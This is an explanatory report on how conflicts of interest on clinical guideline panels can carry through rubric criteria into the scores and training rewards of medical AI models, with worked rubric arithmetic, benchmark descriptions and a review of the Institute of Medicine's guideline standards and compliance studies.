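# Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines and the AI rubric rewards built on them

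## Guidelines, conflicts of interest and rubric rewards

Doctors use clinical guidelines, which are published recommendations for medical care, to decide how to treat patients. Developers of medical AI models now rely on them too, often indirectly. To test or train a model on open-ended health questions, developers use a rubric, which is a list of criteria that each carry points. A second language model scores the answers against the rubric. Many of the criteria repeat what a guideline panel recommended. Some panel members take fees from drug or device companies, and some practise the specialty that provides the service in question. Anyone who builds or audits a rubric therefore has reason to ask where each criterion came from and who voted for the recommendation behind it.

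### How panels make guidelines

Under the definition in the US Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), a guideline recommends how to give patients the best care, based on a systematic review of the evidence and a comparison of the benefits and harms of each option. This definition excludes consensus statements and expert advice, but a rubric writer may still treat them as guidelines. Organisations that produce guidelines include specialty societies (professional associations of cardiologists or radiologists, for example), disease advocacy groups, government agencies, health plans and commercial companies. At the time of the report, one international database listed more than 3,700 guidelines from 39 countries.

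Work on a guideline begins with a question that names a group of patients, a treatment or test, and the alternative to it. Reviewers then carry out a systematic review, in which they search for every relevant study by a method fixed in advance, appraise the studies and sometimes pool the results statistically. The panel usually sees the results in a table. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* (Lima, Mirza and Guyatt, 2023) reproduces a World Health Organization table on baricitinib, a drug for severe COVID-19. Four trials with 10,815 patients gave an estimate of 110 deaths per 1,000 patients with the drug and 130 without it. The plausible range for the reduction was 8 to 30 deaths per 1,000.

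The panel behind the Neurocritical Care Society's *Guidelines for Seizure Prophylaxis in Patients Undergoing Supratentorial Neurosurgery* had only nine members: six physicians, two pharmacists and a nurse. The *Saudi Clinical Practice Guideline* on low back pain and sciatica describes in more detail how its panel reached decisions. The panel met online seven times between December 2022 and May 2023. Before each meeting, members read the evidence and entered provisional judgements in a survey. At the meeting, a methodologist presented the main findings, and the panel settled each judgement by discussion or, if that failed, by a 60% vote, and recorded differing views. Members then voted on the recommendation, and outside experts reviewed the complete document.

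A recommendation normally carries two ratings, which most large guideline organisations assign using a system called GRADE. The certainty rating grades the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers then consider the risk of bias, imprecise estimates, disagreement between studies, indirectness (studies of somewhat different patients or outcomes) and signs that unfavourable results went unpublished.

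A strength rating of "strong" means that all or almost all fully informed patients would choose the recommended option. A rating of "weak" or "conditional" means that most would, but a minority with other values would not.

Panels decide the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence, so they can recommend a treatment on very weak evidence. Lima and colleagues regard a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence as a red flag, with a few exceptions such as life-threatening conditions. Weak evidence is common. The Institute of Medicine cites a study of practice bulletins from the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists in which only 29% of recommendations were based on good and consistent scientific evidence. When the evidence is weak, a recommendation depends more on the panel's judgement, so members' interests can influence it more.

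### What counts as a conflict of interest

Definitions of a conflict of interest differ, and Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues (2026) note in *Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* that none is broadly accepted. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a 2016 study, uses an older definition, in which a conflict is a set of conditions where a secondary interest, such as money, "tends" to influence judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare. The World Health Organization's guideline manual, which *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* quotes, instead defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. A more recent framework, which both Haarmann and Lima use, is also based on risk, and holds that people have a conflict of interest when something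 they stand to gain or care about, whether past, present or future, carries a serious risk of improperly influencing how they judge or act in a given duty.

A conflict of interest creates a risk of bias, so finding one is a reason to examine the recommendation more closely, but it doesn't show that the recommendation is biased. A panel member with a conflict may still vote as the evidence warrants, and members without conflicts can also get it wrong.

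An interest is not automatically a conflict. *Reporting Conflicts of Interest and Funding in Healthcare Guidelines* (Xun, Estill and colleagues, 2024) makes this point in the glossary to its reporting checklist. A minority of the 44 experts who worked on the checklist declared interests, including fees unconnected with the project and seats on related boards. The coordinating team reviewed the declarations, judged that none was a conflict and excluded nobody. When an auditor finds a payment to a panel member, whether it is a conflict likewise depends on its relevance to the recommendation, its nature and size, and how recent it is.

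Several kinds of interest can bear on a guideline:

- **Industry ties** are a person's financial relationships with a company that makes a drug, device or test: speaking fees, research grants, shares.
- **An organisation's own funding** is money that goes to the body behind the guideline. The National Academies' *Conflict of Interest*, a 2009 report, warns that relationships with industry create a risk for sponsoring organisations as well as for individuals. A panel whose members have no personal ties may still work for a society that depends on a manufacturer's support.
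- **Specialty interests** arise because recommendations affect the demand for a specialty's services, or its standing. A radiologist who reads mammograms for a living has a stake in advice about screening even if no company has ever paid them anything.
- **Intellectual interests** come from a person's own research, earlier guideline work or public positions.

Different kinds of conflict call for different checks. For money that supports the guideline project itself, Xun and colleagues would look mainly at how far the funder took part in the work, which is a separate question from the size and date of one member's fees. Research has also covered the categories unevenly. Haarmann and colleagues reviewed 48 publications on institutional conflicts in health research at organisations that also provide care. Of these, 47 mentioned direct financial benefits to the institution, such as gifts and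 grants, and only 13 mentioned gains from increased services. In *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines*, Brems, Wagner and colleagues (2023) set out to count such conflicts because comparatively little was known about them. One person can have all of these conflicts at once. A cardiologist who ran a company's trial may have a grant from the company, a finding to defend and a clinic that offers the treatment.

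### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

Suppose a patient with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes asks a model which medicine to start, and a guideline panel has recommended a new group of tablets, "class A". A rubric for the answer might look like this invented example.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends a class A tablet as the first treatment | +6 |
| Asks about kidney disease before naming a medicine | +5 |
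| Explains how to recognise low blood sugar | +4 |
| Tells the patient to change doses without consulting a clinician | −5 |

The first criterion repeats the panel's recommendation, so that panel's document is its source guideline. A language model called the grader reads the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and returns "met" or "not met". For the last criterion, "met" means the answer did the unwanted thing the criterion describes.

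HealthBench, the best-known rubric test of medical models, uses this rule:

score = (points of all criteria met, penalties included) ÷ (all positive points available)

An answer that recommends a class A tablet, explains low blood sugar and tells the patient to adjust the dose alone would earn 6 + 4 − 5 = 5 of 15 possible points, a score of 0.33. It loses no points for omitting the question about kidney disease, but that question's five points still count toward the 15. A single answer can score below zero. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, clips only the final average to between 0 and 1.

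A more careful answer includes a question about the kidneys, explains low blood sugar, gives no unsafe advice and recommends an older medicine. It scores 9 ÷ 15, or 0.60. The same answer with a class A tablet in place of the older medicine would score 1.00. Following the panel's recommendation therefore adds 0.40 to the score, regardless of who sat on the panel or how certain the evidence was.

A met-or-not-met criterion also can't show how strong a recommendation is unless the criterion's author writes the strength into the wording. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), physicians did something close to this by matching phrases such as "should be considered" and "diagnostic of" to the certainty of the evidence.

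The score that measures a model in a test becomes a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, the grader scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The procedure repeats this over thousands of questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used 12,519 medical prompts in this way. The model receives one number per answer, with no explanation of which rubric line earned it or why that line was in the rubric.

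Unlike HealthBench's, their formula gives an answer credit for each penalty it avoids and divides by the sum of all points, ignoring minus signs. The unsafe answer above therefore gets 10 ÷ 20, or 0.50 instead of 0.33, and the class A criterion is worth 0.30 instead of 0.40. An auditor needs the formula as well as the list of criteria, because the same criterion can count for more in one system than in another.

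### HealthBench

OpenAI researchers built HealthBench with 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties. It contains 5,000 health conversations. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that a language model generated most of them from situations physicians had listed, and that physicians then wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). About 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. The rest concern context, communication and following instructions.

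OpenAI's GPT-4.1 does the grading. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a later benchmark that reuses the HealthBench score formula, reports the grader's agreement with physicians as a macro-F1 of 0.709, where 1 is perfect and "met" and "not met" count equally. Physicians agreed with one another about as well. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

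Agreement with physicians does not show that the grader is right. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, examined 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians each judged whether an answer was factually accurate. The labels are equally compatible with GPT-4.1 being right in 66.2% of those cases and in all of them, because clinicians' opinions are the dataset's only check on the truth.

*GAPS* (2025) points out that HealthBench does not state why some criteria carry more points than others and has no formal link between its rubrics and the medical evidence. Without that link, it is hard to trace a criterion to its source. *GAPS* instead generates criteria automatically from guidelines. This makes the source visible, but it also lets the guideline panel's decisions affect the score more directly.

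Rubric writers can also have conflicts of interest. The physicians who worked on *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* declared potential conflicts concerning the models under test, related products and guideline organisations. Anyone with a direct conflict recused themselves from the final decision on the relevant criterion.

### From the panel to the model

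A conflict of interest on a guideline panel could affect a trained model in several steps. The conflict could influence the panel's recommendation, a rubric criterion could repeat that recommendation, and the model could then learn from a reward based on the criterion. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

Researchers have counted conflicts of interest on guideline panels many times. They have also compared the recommendations of conflicted and unconflicted authors, though Lima and colleagues consider it still uncertain how much conflicts influence recommendations. Kaul and Khurshid directly measured the link between recommendations and rubric criteria in HealthBench Professional, a 2026 companion test built on conversations that medical professionals started. They could ground about 86% of its clinical criteria in a guideline or similar document, but they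 did not examine who sat on the panels behind those documents. Converting the criteria into a reward is arithmetic, apart from the grader's mistakes.

For the last step, Mahmoud and colleagues found that training on a rubric reward raises the rubric score. The claim that a model would also take on the slant of a panel with conflicts of interest is an inference from separate studies, none of which followed a recommendation from the panel's vote to the model's answers.

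## Tracing a rubric criterion to its guideline

Before checking a guideline panel for conflicts of interest, an auditor has to find out which panel wrote the guideline a criterion is based on. Some criteria come with a citation, many don't, and a few refer to guidelines in general without naming one. How long the search takes depends largely on how the rubric's developers produced the criterion.

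### How guideline content enters a rubric

Physicians bring guidelines into a rubric whenever they write criteria from what they have read or learned. A reader can't tell from a HealthBench criterion whether its writer consulted a guideline, remembered one or drew on experience with patients.

Physicians can also start from the guideline. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* presents Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language test. The specialists who built it searched current guidelines and consensus statements for rules with a defined group of patients, a threshold and a recommended action. They then wrote a short patient scenario around each rule, so they knew the source of each scenario before writing it. This part of the benchmark has 852 scenarios and 3,100 criteria.

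AMEGA, a 2024 benchmark of how well models follow guidelines, also takes its weighted criteria from guidelines. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 135 open-ended questions on 20 patient cases. Its sources are the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres. An audit needs the specific guideline and edition as well as the organisation's name, because each guideline has its own panel and the membership can change between editions.

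Software can generate the criteria instead. *GAPS* started from the 2025 NCCN guideline on non-small cell lung cancer, collected three levels of citations from it, and then froze the collection. For each question, a language-model agent specifies the patients, treatment, alternative and outcome. It searches the collection for guidelines first, then systematic reviews, then randomised trials, and finally observational studies. It drafts an answer from what it finds and breaks the draft into criteria, keeping the citations. The published set has 1,691 criteria for 92 questions.

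The limits of this collection add to the panel's influence. The agent can use only papers within three citation steps of the guideline, so it may miss a trial that the panel overlooked, and it can't use criticism published after the guideline. The developers describe the search order as the GRADE hierarchy, but putting guidelines first treats the panel's judgement as if it were the best evidence.

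The scoring in *GAPS* strengthens the effect. "Must-have" criteria give credit for the main recommendation, and a separate group of criteria deducts points for inferior choices, such as a second-line treatment where a first-line one is indicated. An answer that recommends a different first-line drug from the panel's can miss the credit and also lose points. *GAPS* is a benchmark, and its developers did not use the criteria to train a model. They report 90% agreement between the automated grading and five senior clinicians, but this doesn't show whether the criteria are sound.

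Benchmarks that look independent may share a source. Tan and colleagues also list MedGuide, a set of 7,747 multiple-choice questions built on NCCN decision trees for 17 types of cancer. If two of these benchmarks use the same NCCN guideline, a conflict of interest on its panel could affect the scores in both.

Some criteria leave the choice of guideline to the grader. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed HealthBench's criteria for tasks involving health data into 29 general ones that developers can reuse with other medical prompts. Software grouped criteria with similar meanings, experts refined the groups, and each group became one general criterion. Criterion 24 requires an answer to be "according to the latest clinical guidelines related to the condition". Criterion 19 requires the correct diagnosis "based on latest clinical guidelines and evidence", with further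 tests if necessary.

Yang and colleagues use these criteria as training rewards. For each prompt, a language model selects an average of 11.5 relevant criteria. The grader then gives +1 for each wanted criterion that the answer meets and −1 for each unwanted one, and the reward is the average of these scores. The grader receives only the criterion, the prompt and the final answer, so it has to rely on its training for the content of "the latest clinical guidelines". A verdict of "met" does not record which document the grader relied on.

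Models are much better at recognising recommendations than at naming the guidelines they come from. Tan and colleagues tested eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, on 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. When a recommendation came up in a conversation, the models recognised it in 71% to 90% of cases but gave the right guideline title in 4% to 30%.

The ten systems in the later Med Evidence Bench, including GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, each answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions correctly when the question named the guideline. When they had to interpret a laboratory report, they earned on average only 16.5% of the points available for stating the relevant rule and naming a source. The prompts did not ask for sources, so the low score partly reflects how often models cite them without being asked. To audit a "latest guidelines" criterion, a developer would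 have to make the grader name its source for every verdict, then check that the source exists and supports the verdict.

Condensing criteria also discards information. In an example Yang and colleagues gave their human checkers, a criterion recommending sputum culture and urine antigen testing matches the general criterion about appropriate tests. An auditor could look for the guideline behind the specific criterion, but the general one includes no test or disease to search for.

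In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) propose deliberately anchoring rewards in version-controlled guidelines that include systematic reviews and GRADE ratings. They argue that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion risks building regional biases and individual clinicians' habits into its scores. Their roadmap links each rubric to guidelines, weights the scoring by the strength of the evidence and allows the context to override a guideline.

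Basing criteria on guidelines would reduce the effect of one physician's habits, because a panel's agreed recommendation depends less on any single person. It would not remove an interest that many panel members share, such as fees from the same manufacturer or work in the same specialty. A biased guideline would push every criterion based on it in the same direction, whereas the biases of HealthBench's many physicians may partly cancel out. The proposal's evidence weighting helps more with this problem, because if criteria with weak evidence count for less, the recommendations that depend most on a panel's judgement also have less effect on the reward.

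### How many criteria match a guideline

Kaul and Khurshid measured how far the physician-written criteria in HealthBench Professional overlap with guidelines. They examined all 1,135 criteria, which cover 525 conversations. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, first set aside the criteria with no clinical content, and the researchers checked all 150 of these by hand. For each remaining criterion, an agent running on the same model looked for a guideline or similar authoritative document and a supporting passage to quote.

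| Result | Criteria | Share of the 985 clinical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A quoted passage supports the criterion | 881 | 89.4% |
| The guideline has no information on the point | 67 | 6.8% |
| The guideline contradicts the criterion | 28 | 2.8% |
| The guideline notes a gap in the evidence or a lack of consensus | 9 | 0.9% |
| Not clinical (formatting or asking for context, for example) | 150 | – |

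After inspecting the results by hand, Kaul and Khurshid assumed an error rate of at most 3% and lowered the 89% to about 86%. The 86% figure is a rough estimate because it depends on that assumption.

Any audit should examine the 28 contradicted criteria early. The physician may have made a mistake, followed newer evidence or another guideline, or deliberately disagreed with the panel. In the last case, changing the criterion to match the guideline would remove one of the few independent opinions in the rubric. Kaul and Khurshid published their verdict on every criterion, so an auditor can review each case.

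The 86% is higher than the rate in practice, where large studies generally find that only about 55% to 60% of care follows guidelines. One possible explanation is that physicians grading in the abstract may defer to documents instead of using the full range of their expertise. Some research also suggests that physicians follow guidelines less closely when they treat their own relatives, perhaps because they tailor the care more.

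The comparison is only suggestive, because one figure is a share of written criteria and the other is a share of care delivered. A doctor may depart from a guideline because they ran out of time, forgot a test or had a patient who refused, and none of this affects someone writing a rubric. The studies of practice that Kaul and Khurshid cite are also old, from 2003 and 2012. Even so, the 86% means that a rubric written entirely by physicians is not necessarily an independent check on guideline panels.

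### What a matching passage can't prove

Kaul and Khurshid's agent started from finished criteria and searched for guidelines that supported them. A match shows that the rubric and the guideline overlap, but not that the guideline led the physician to write the criterion. The physician and the guideline panel may have read the same trial, or both may be repeating something every medical student learns. Thousands of guidelines are in print, so a search is also likely to find support for almost any mainstream advice.

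A guideline caused a criterion if the physician would have written something else had the panel decided differently. In the diabetes rubric from the previous section, one criterion rewards asking about kidney disease before naming a medicine. A guideline may well contain this advice, but many physicians would ask anyway, because kidney disease affects which drugs are safe. The criterion that rewards a class A tablet as the first treatment is more likely to come from a panel, because panels choose between reasonable drugs.

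Some evidence is stronger than a matching passage. The physician may have cited the guideline, or the criterion may repeat a detail found in only one guideline, such as an unusual cut-off or follow-up interval. Where two guidelines disagree, the criterion may match only one of them. Developers may also have changed a criterion soon after a new edition of the guideline came out.

The reward favours class A tablets wherever the physician got the idea. But an auditor who wants to conclude that a panel's conflict of interest affected the reward needs evidence that the idea came from the panel's guideline, as does a developer who expects to fix the criterion by switching to a different guideline.

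A matching passage doesn't prove that the advice is right, either. Kaul and Khurshid, who would rather test models against real treatment outcomes, wrote a multiple-choice question based on a published case in which the drug ivacaftor resolved a woman's recurrent pancreatitis. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the question, the drug's official label and another team's prompts for verifying such questions. The model confirmed the wrong answer, "ineffective", because the label did not list this use. Two newer Gemini models made the same mistake. When Kaul and Khurshid added the case report, all three chose "effective, with low certainty". Low certainty is appropriate because a single case is weak evidence. The experiment shows that checking an answer against a document measures agreement with the document, which may leave out relevant evidence.

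### Linking each criterion to a passage

Med Evidence Bench avoided much of this guesswork by recording sources as the rubric was built. Each criterion that makes a medical claim links to that claim, the claim links to a record of one version of a document, and the record links to the exact passage. The passages come from a controlled collection of about 40,000 guidelines, consensus statements, standards and textbooks.

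A language-model tool checks every chain and marks the criterion as verified, as lacking sufficient evidence, or as resting on evidence that does not apply to the case. Physicians review each finding, revise the criteria, and resubmit them until the chain is complete and the evidence applies to the case.

Checking whether the evidence applies can catch errors that a search for matching text would miss. Kaul and Khurshid found one such error in an answer from OpenEvidence, a medical AI service that cites guidelines and other authoritative documents. The service recommended a statin for a 37-year-old man based on a 2018 US cholesterol guideline. The guideline contains that recommendation, but the man was three years too young for it. The tool in Med Evidence Bench compares the patient's age and condition, the type of test, units, threshold, country and document version.

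Recording the version also helps when a panel revises a guideline, because developers can list every criterion that relies on the old passage and recheck it. Med Evidence Bench has not yet evaluated this process across successive editions.

The record is incomplete for an audit of conflicts of interest. It includes the issuing organisation and keeps the certainty of the evidence separate from the strength of the recommendation, but it does not list the panel's members or the guideline's funder. The benchmark's conflict rule covers its own physicians, not the people who wrote the guidelines. The team also ranks sources by document type, with current evidence-based guidelines and regulatory safety documents at the top, so a guideline from a panel with many industry ties could be in the highest tier.

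### A provenance record

An auditor can add the people and money behind a recommendation to this kind of record. The example below does so for the class A criterion, and all of its entries are invented.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion and points | Recommends a class A tablet as the first treatment, +6 |
| Medical claim | Class A tablets are the best first medicine for newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes |
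| Document and version | National guideline on type 2 diabetes, fourth edition, March 2025 |
| Passage | Recommendation 12, quoted in full |
| Patients covered | Adults without advanced kidney disease |
| Strength and certainty | Conditional recommendation, low-certainty evidence |
| Issuing body | National diabetes society |
| Panel | 16 members, with their roles, declared interests and votes on recommendation 12 |
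| Funder | The society, which receives grants from two drug companies |
| Basis for the link | A later search; the criterion's writer gave no source |
| Other guidelines that fit | A government guideline that recommends an older medicine first |
| Earlier source | An international guideline from 2023 with the same wording |

The recommendation is only conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence, but the criterion gives six points for a class A tablet and none for a reasonable alternative. This problem is visible in the record before anyone looks into the panel.

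The panel entry should describe the edition that the criterion relies on, because a later edition may have had a different panel. Where possible, it should also show who voted on the individual recommendation, since a member may have sat out one vote and taken part in the others. The basis for linking the criterion to the guideline matters too, because a citation by the criterion's writer is better evidence that the guideline influenced the criterion than a match somebody found later.

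Software can fill in much of the record. Tan and colleagues extracted the publishing institution, date, country, specialty, strength and level of evidence for each of their 32,155 recommendations, and the clinicians who reviewed the results found almost all of the information correct. The fields did not include panel members, their interests or funders, so an auditor would have to gather these separately, starting with the guideline's own disclosures. Many criteria can share a guideline, which reduces this work. For example, all 1,691 criteria in *GAPS* start from one guideline.

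### When the trail breaks

Sometimes several guidelines fit the same criterion. The 2018 US cholesterol guideline focuses on LDL cholesterol, the amount of cholesterol that certain particles in the blood carry. Kaul and Khurshid point out that the Canadian Cardiovascular Society's 2021 guidelines also give a primary role to apolipoprotein B, which reflects the number of particles. A criterion about cholesterol testing could be based on either document, and each has its own panel.

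The Med Evidence Bench team compares the patients, conditions and recommendations in each candidate guideline and refers unresolved cases to independent experts. The benchmark's sources are mostly Chinese, and the team acknowledges that an answer based on equivalent international guidance may not receive credit.

An auditor should record every guideline relevant to the criterion and note whether the guidelines agree. If several panels reached the same recommendation independently, a conflict of interest on one of them is less worrying. If the guidelines disagree, the answer that earns the points depends on which one was used as the source, so the auditor needs to know who chose it and why.

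A criterion without a citation is harder to trace, because the auditor has to search for a source and may stop at the first plausible match. A failed search is also inconclusive. Kaul and Khurshid's agent could not support 67 criteria because the guideline it consulted did not cover them, but another document might have. Marking such a criterion as untraced is better than assigning it to the closest guideline, which could lead the auditor to examine the wrong panel.

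Guidelines can also copy from one another. In the example record, the national society used the same wording as an earlier international guideline. If nobody on the national panel has industry ties, an auditor who checks only that panel might approve the criterion, even though the preference for class A tablets came from the international panel, whose members may have had such ties.

Copying also makes a recommendation look better supported than it is. If five guidelines took the same sentence from a sixth, the six do not represent independent decisions. Signs of copying include identical wording, shared references and a statement that the panel adapted another guideline. *GAPS* followed citations backwards to collect papers, and an auditor could do the same to find where a recommendation began. If it came from an earlier guideline, the auditor should check both panels for conflicts of interest,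 since one made the original decision and the other chose to repeat it.

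## What the Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards require of a panel

After identifying the panel behind a criterion, an auditor judges how well the panel's organisers controlled its members' conflicts of interest. Researchers often measure this against the eight standards in the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*. The standards cover how a panel works, and meeting them does not guarantee good advice.

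### Why Congress asked for standards

By 2008, many guidelines contradicted one another, and doctors had little way to tell which to trust. Congress responded in the Medicare Improvements for Patients and Providers Act of 2008 by requesting two studies, one on methods for systematic reviews and one on methods for guidelines. The government commissioned both from the Institute of Medicine in July 2009. The guideline committee reviewed more than 2,500 articles and took evidence from guideline organisations. It relied on expert consensus where research was lacking, and it expected others to test the standards in practice.

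The eight standards ask guideline organisations to:

1. publish how they develop and fund the guideline;
2. have panel members declare their conflicts of interest, and limit the role of people who have them;
3. include methodologists, clinicians from several fields and people whom the guideline will affect;
4. use systematic reviews that meet a companion set of standards;
5. rate the strength of each recommendation, weighing benefits, harms, the certainty of the evidence and patients' values;
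6. state exactly what clinicians should do and in which circumstances;
7. invite outside experts, organisations and patients to review the draft, and let the public comment;
8. set a date for the next update, follow new studies and revise the guideline when the evidence changes.

### The conflict-of-interest standard, clause by clause

Under the second standard, everyone being considered for the panel should give the organisers a written declaration, before the panel is formed, of current and planned activities that bear on the guideline. The declaration should include commercial, intellectual and institutional interests, as well as work for patient groups. Commercial interests include consulting contracts and any clinical service that provides a substantial part of a doctor's income, such as an operation a surgeon performs that the guideline will discuss. The disclosure clause does not mention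 past interests, so a doctor whose contract with a drug company ended last month could leave it out and still comply.

Before work starts, the prospective panel should discuss every member's conflicts, and each member should explain how theirs could influence the guideline or a particular recommendation. This discussion may help because people notice influence on others more readily than on themselves. In a survey that the Institute of Medicine cites, 7% of guideline developers believed their relationships with industry had affected their own recommendations, while nearly 20% believed this of their co-authors.

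Under the divestment clause, members should give up investments that they or their families hold in any entity whose interests the guideline could affect. They should also not take part in those entities' marketing or serve on their advisory boards. The clause doesn't mention research grants, so a member could keep a company grant, although it would still count as a conflict.

Ideally, no panel member should have a conflict of interest. The committee accepted that some panels can't work without conflicted members, such as specialists who earn much of their income from the services in question. Conflicted members should then be a minority, and no chair or co-chair should have a conflict. A chair has more influence than other members because the chair runs the discussion. The standard sets no minimum payment that counts as a conflict and does not require recusal, although the committee discusses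 recusal as one way to manage a conflict.

The last clause gives funders no role in developing the guideline. The committee described a guideline on severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, whose main funder was Eli Lilly. Lilly sold a drug for the condition, and many panel members had relationships with the company. Lilly and the panel said the recommendations were based on high-quality randomised trials. Critics replied that the panel had undervalued other studies of standard treatments and had not addressed concerns about the drug's side effects. The clause would keep such a company out of the panel's work but still let it pay for the guideline. Some experts want medical societies to refuse all industry money for guidelines.

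### Who else should be on the panel

The third standard, on panel composition, deals with the interests that members of a specialty share. The committee cited research in which people who performed a procedure judged it appropriate more often than others did. Under the standard, a panel should therefore have a balance of clinicians, methodologists and people from the affected population. A current or former patient and a representative of a patient or consumer group should take part at least when the panel frames its questions and reviews the draft. Both should be trained to appraise evidence.

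Patient representatives can have conflicts too, for example if a drug company funds their organisation. On panel size, one review the committee cites suggests that a group's judgements become much less reliable with fewer than about six members and improve little beyond 12.

### Applying the standards to a panel of 15

In the previous section's invented record, the preference for class A tablets traced back to a 2023 international guideline. Suppose that guideline's panel had nine diabetes specialists, two general practitioners, a pharmacist, a nurse, a methodologist and a patient.

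Five of the specialists and one general practitioner have financial ties to companies that make diabetes drugs. One of those specialists is a co-chair, and another owns shares. A sixth specialist led a government-funded trial of a class A tablet, and the methodologist has published papers in favour of these drugs. The other three specialists earn most of their income from clinics that would monitor patients on the new tablets.

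| Interests counted | Members with a conflict | Share of the panel | No more than a minority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ties only | 6 of 15 | 40% | Yes |
| Industry ties and intellectual interests | 8 of 15 | 53% | No |
| The above and income from relevant services | 11 of 15 | 73% | No |

The standard covers all three kinds of interest, so the last row applies. An organisation that counts only company money could report that its panel met the minority rule. The co-chair's fees break the standard however interests are counted, and so do the shares unless their owner sells them.

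Removing four conflicted members would leave seven on a panel of 11, which is still a majority. The organisers would have to replace those four with people who have no conflicts, so that seven of the 15 members had conflicts. To meet the third standard, they would also need to include someone from a patient or consumer group.

### How well organisations and panels comply

Most guideline organisations ask members to disclose their interests, but many have no rule for what happens after disclosure. Brems, Davis and Clayton (2021), in *Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines*, identified 46 organisations that had each published at least five guidelines in 2018 and 2019. They found public conflict-of-interest policies for 36 and compared these with seven clauses of the standard. The table also includes recusal, which they recorded separately.

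| Policy requirement | Policies, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Members disclose interests before work begins | 33 (92%) |
| Most of the panel has no conflict | 16 (44%) |
| No chair or co-chair has a conflict | 15 (42%) |
| Conflicted members don't vote on affected recommendations | 14 (39%) |
| Conflicted members don't work on the affected section | 12 (33%) |
| Members divest before starting work | 5 (14%) |
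| Members explain how a conflict could influence the guideline | 2 (6%) |

The paper's abstract links the 6% figure to divestment, but the clause number and detailed results match the requirement to explain a conflict. Only one policy met all seven clauses, and 31 met four or fewer.

Panels did not always follow their organisations' rules. Brems and colleagues checked the disclosures in five guidelines from each organisation. Of the 16 organisations that limited conflicted members to a minority, 12 broke the rule at least once. Of the 15 that barred conflicted chairs, 10 broke that rule at least once. These counts include every interest that members declared, even if the organisation had judged it irrelevant, which could make compliance look worse than it was. Undeclared interests would make it look better.

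Guideline manuals show a similar gap. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding* examined 57 manuals available by September 2021. All 54 manuals with a conflict-of-interest policy required disclosure, but only 35 addressed how to manage a conflict. Of the 28 manuals with guidance on funding, half called for authors to state that the funder's views had not affected the recommendations. Only five recommended limiting the funder's role.

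Two 2018 research letters in *JAMA Internal Medicine* checked guideline authors against Open Payments, a US government database of payments that companies report making to doctors. MDedge's *Guideline authors inconsistently disclose conflicts* describes the first, in which Rishad Khan and colleagues studied 18 guidelines, published between 2013 and 2017, on ten high-revenue drugs. Of the 160 authors, 91 (57%) had received money from a company that sold one of these drugs, and 41 of those 91 had not disclosed it. The median undeclared payment was $522, but the middle half of the values ranged from $0 to $40,444.

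None of the 18 guidelines fully met the IOM standards, according to an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Consider conflict-free guidelines the UK way*. Fourteen had chairs who had received industry payments, and ten had panels on which most members had. Khan's team had no voting records, so they couldn't tell whether the paid members had recused themselves or even voted against the drug.

Tyler Combs and colleagues wrote the second letter, on 15 guidelines that the American College of Gastroenterology published from 2014 to 2016. The Hospitalist reports that 53% of the guidelines' 83 authors had received industry payments.

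More recent guidelines do somewhat better. *Trustworthiness of treatment clinical practice guidelines has modestly improved since the introduction* (Ghadimi, Guyatt and colleagues, 2025) compared random samples of 70 treatment guidelines from 2010 and 70 from 2022. Pairs of reviewers scored each guideline from 1 to 5 on items based on the IOM standards. The average score on four critical items, which include the management of financial conflicts, rose from 2.28 to 2.74. The number of guidelines that averaged at least 4, which counts as acceptable, rose from two (2.9%) to 13 (18.6%).

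Disclosure of funding and the handling of financial conflicts improved most. But more than four in five of the 2022 guidelines still fell short on the critical items, even though the sample included only guidelines informed by a systematic review. A rubric developer therefore can't assume that a recent guideline meets the standards.

### Instruments for checking a guideline

Auditors can use several published instruments instead of devising their own checks. The widely accepted AGREE II covers a guideline's methods, reporting and practical use. *Modifications to the NEATS instrument for more appropriate and reproducible assessment* (Ghadimi, Guyatt and Brignardello‐Petersen, 2024) notes that AGREE II leaves out important details of how the systematic review was done. NEATS, which the US National Guideline Clearinghouse used, turns the eight IOM standards into 15 items, three of them about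 the systematic review.

NEATS has a different weakness. A guideline can score well on several of its items just by reporting what the panel did, even if the panel did it badly. A panel could report that it searched one database with poor search terms and still satisfy the item on searching. Ghadimi and colleagues reworded such items and added questions that guide the user to a score. They changed the item on conflicts, which asked whether the panel disclosed and managed them, to ask whether it managed them "appropriately".

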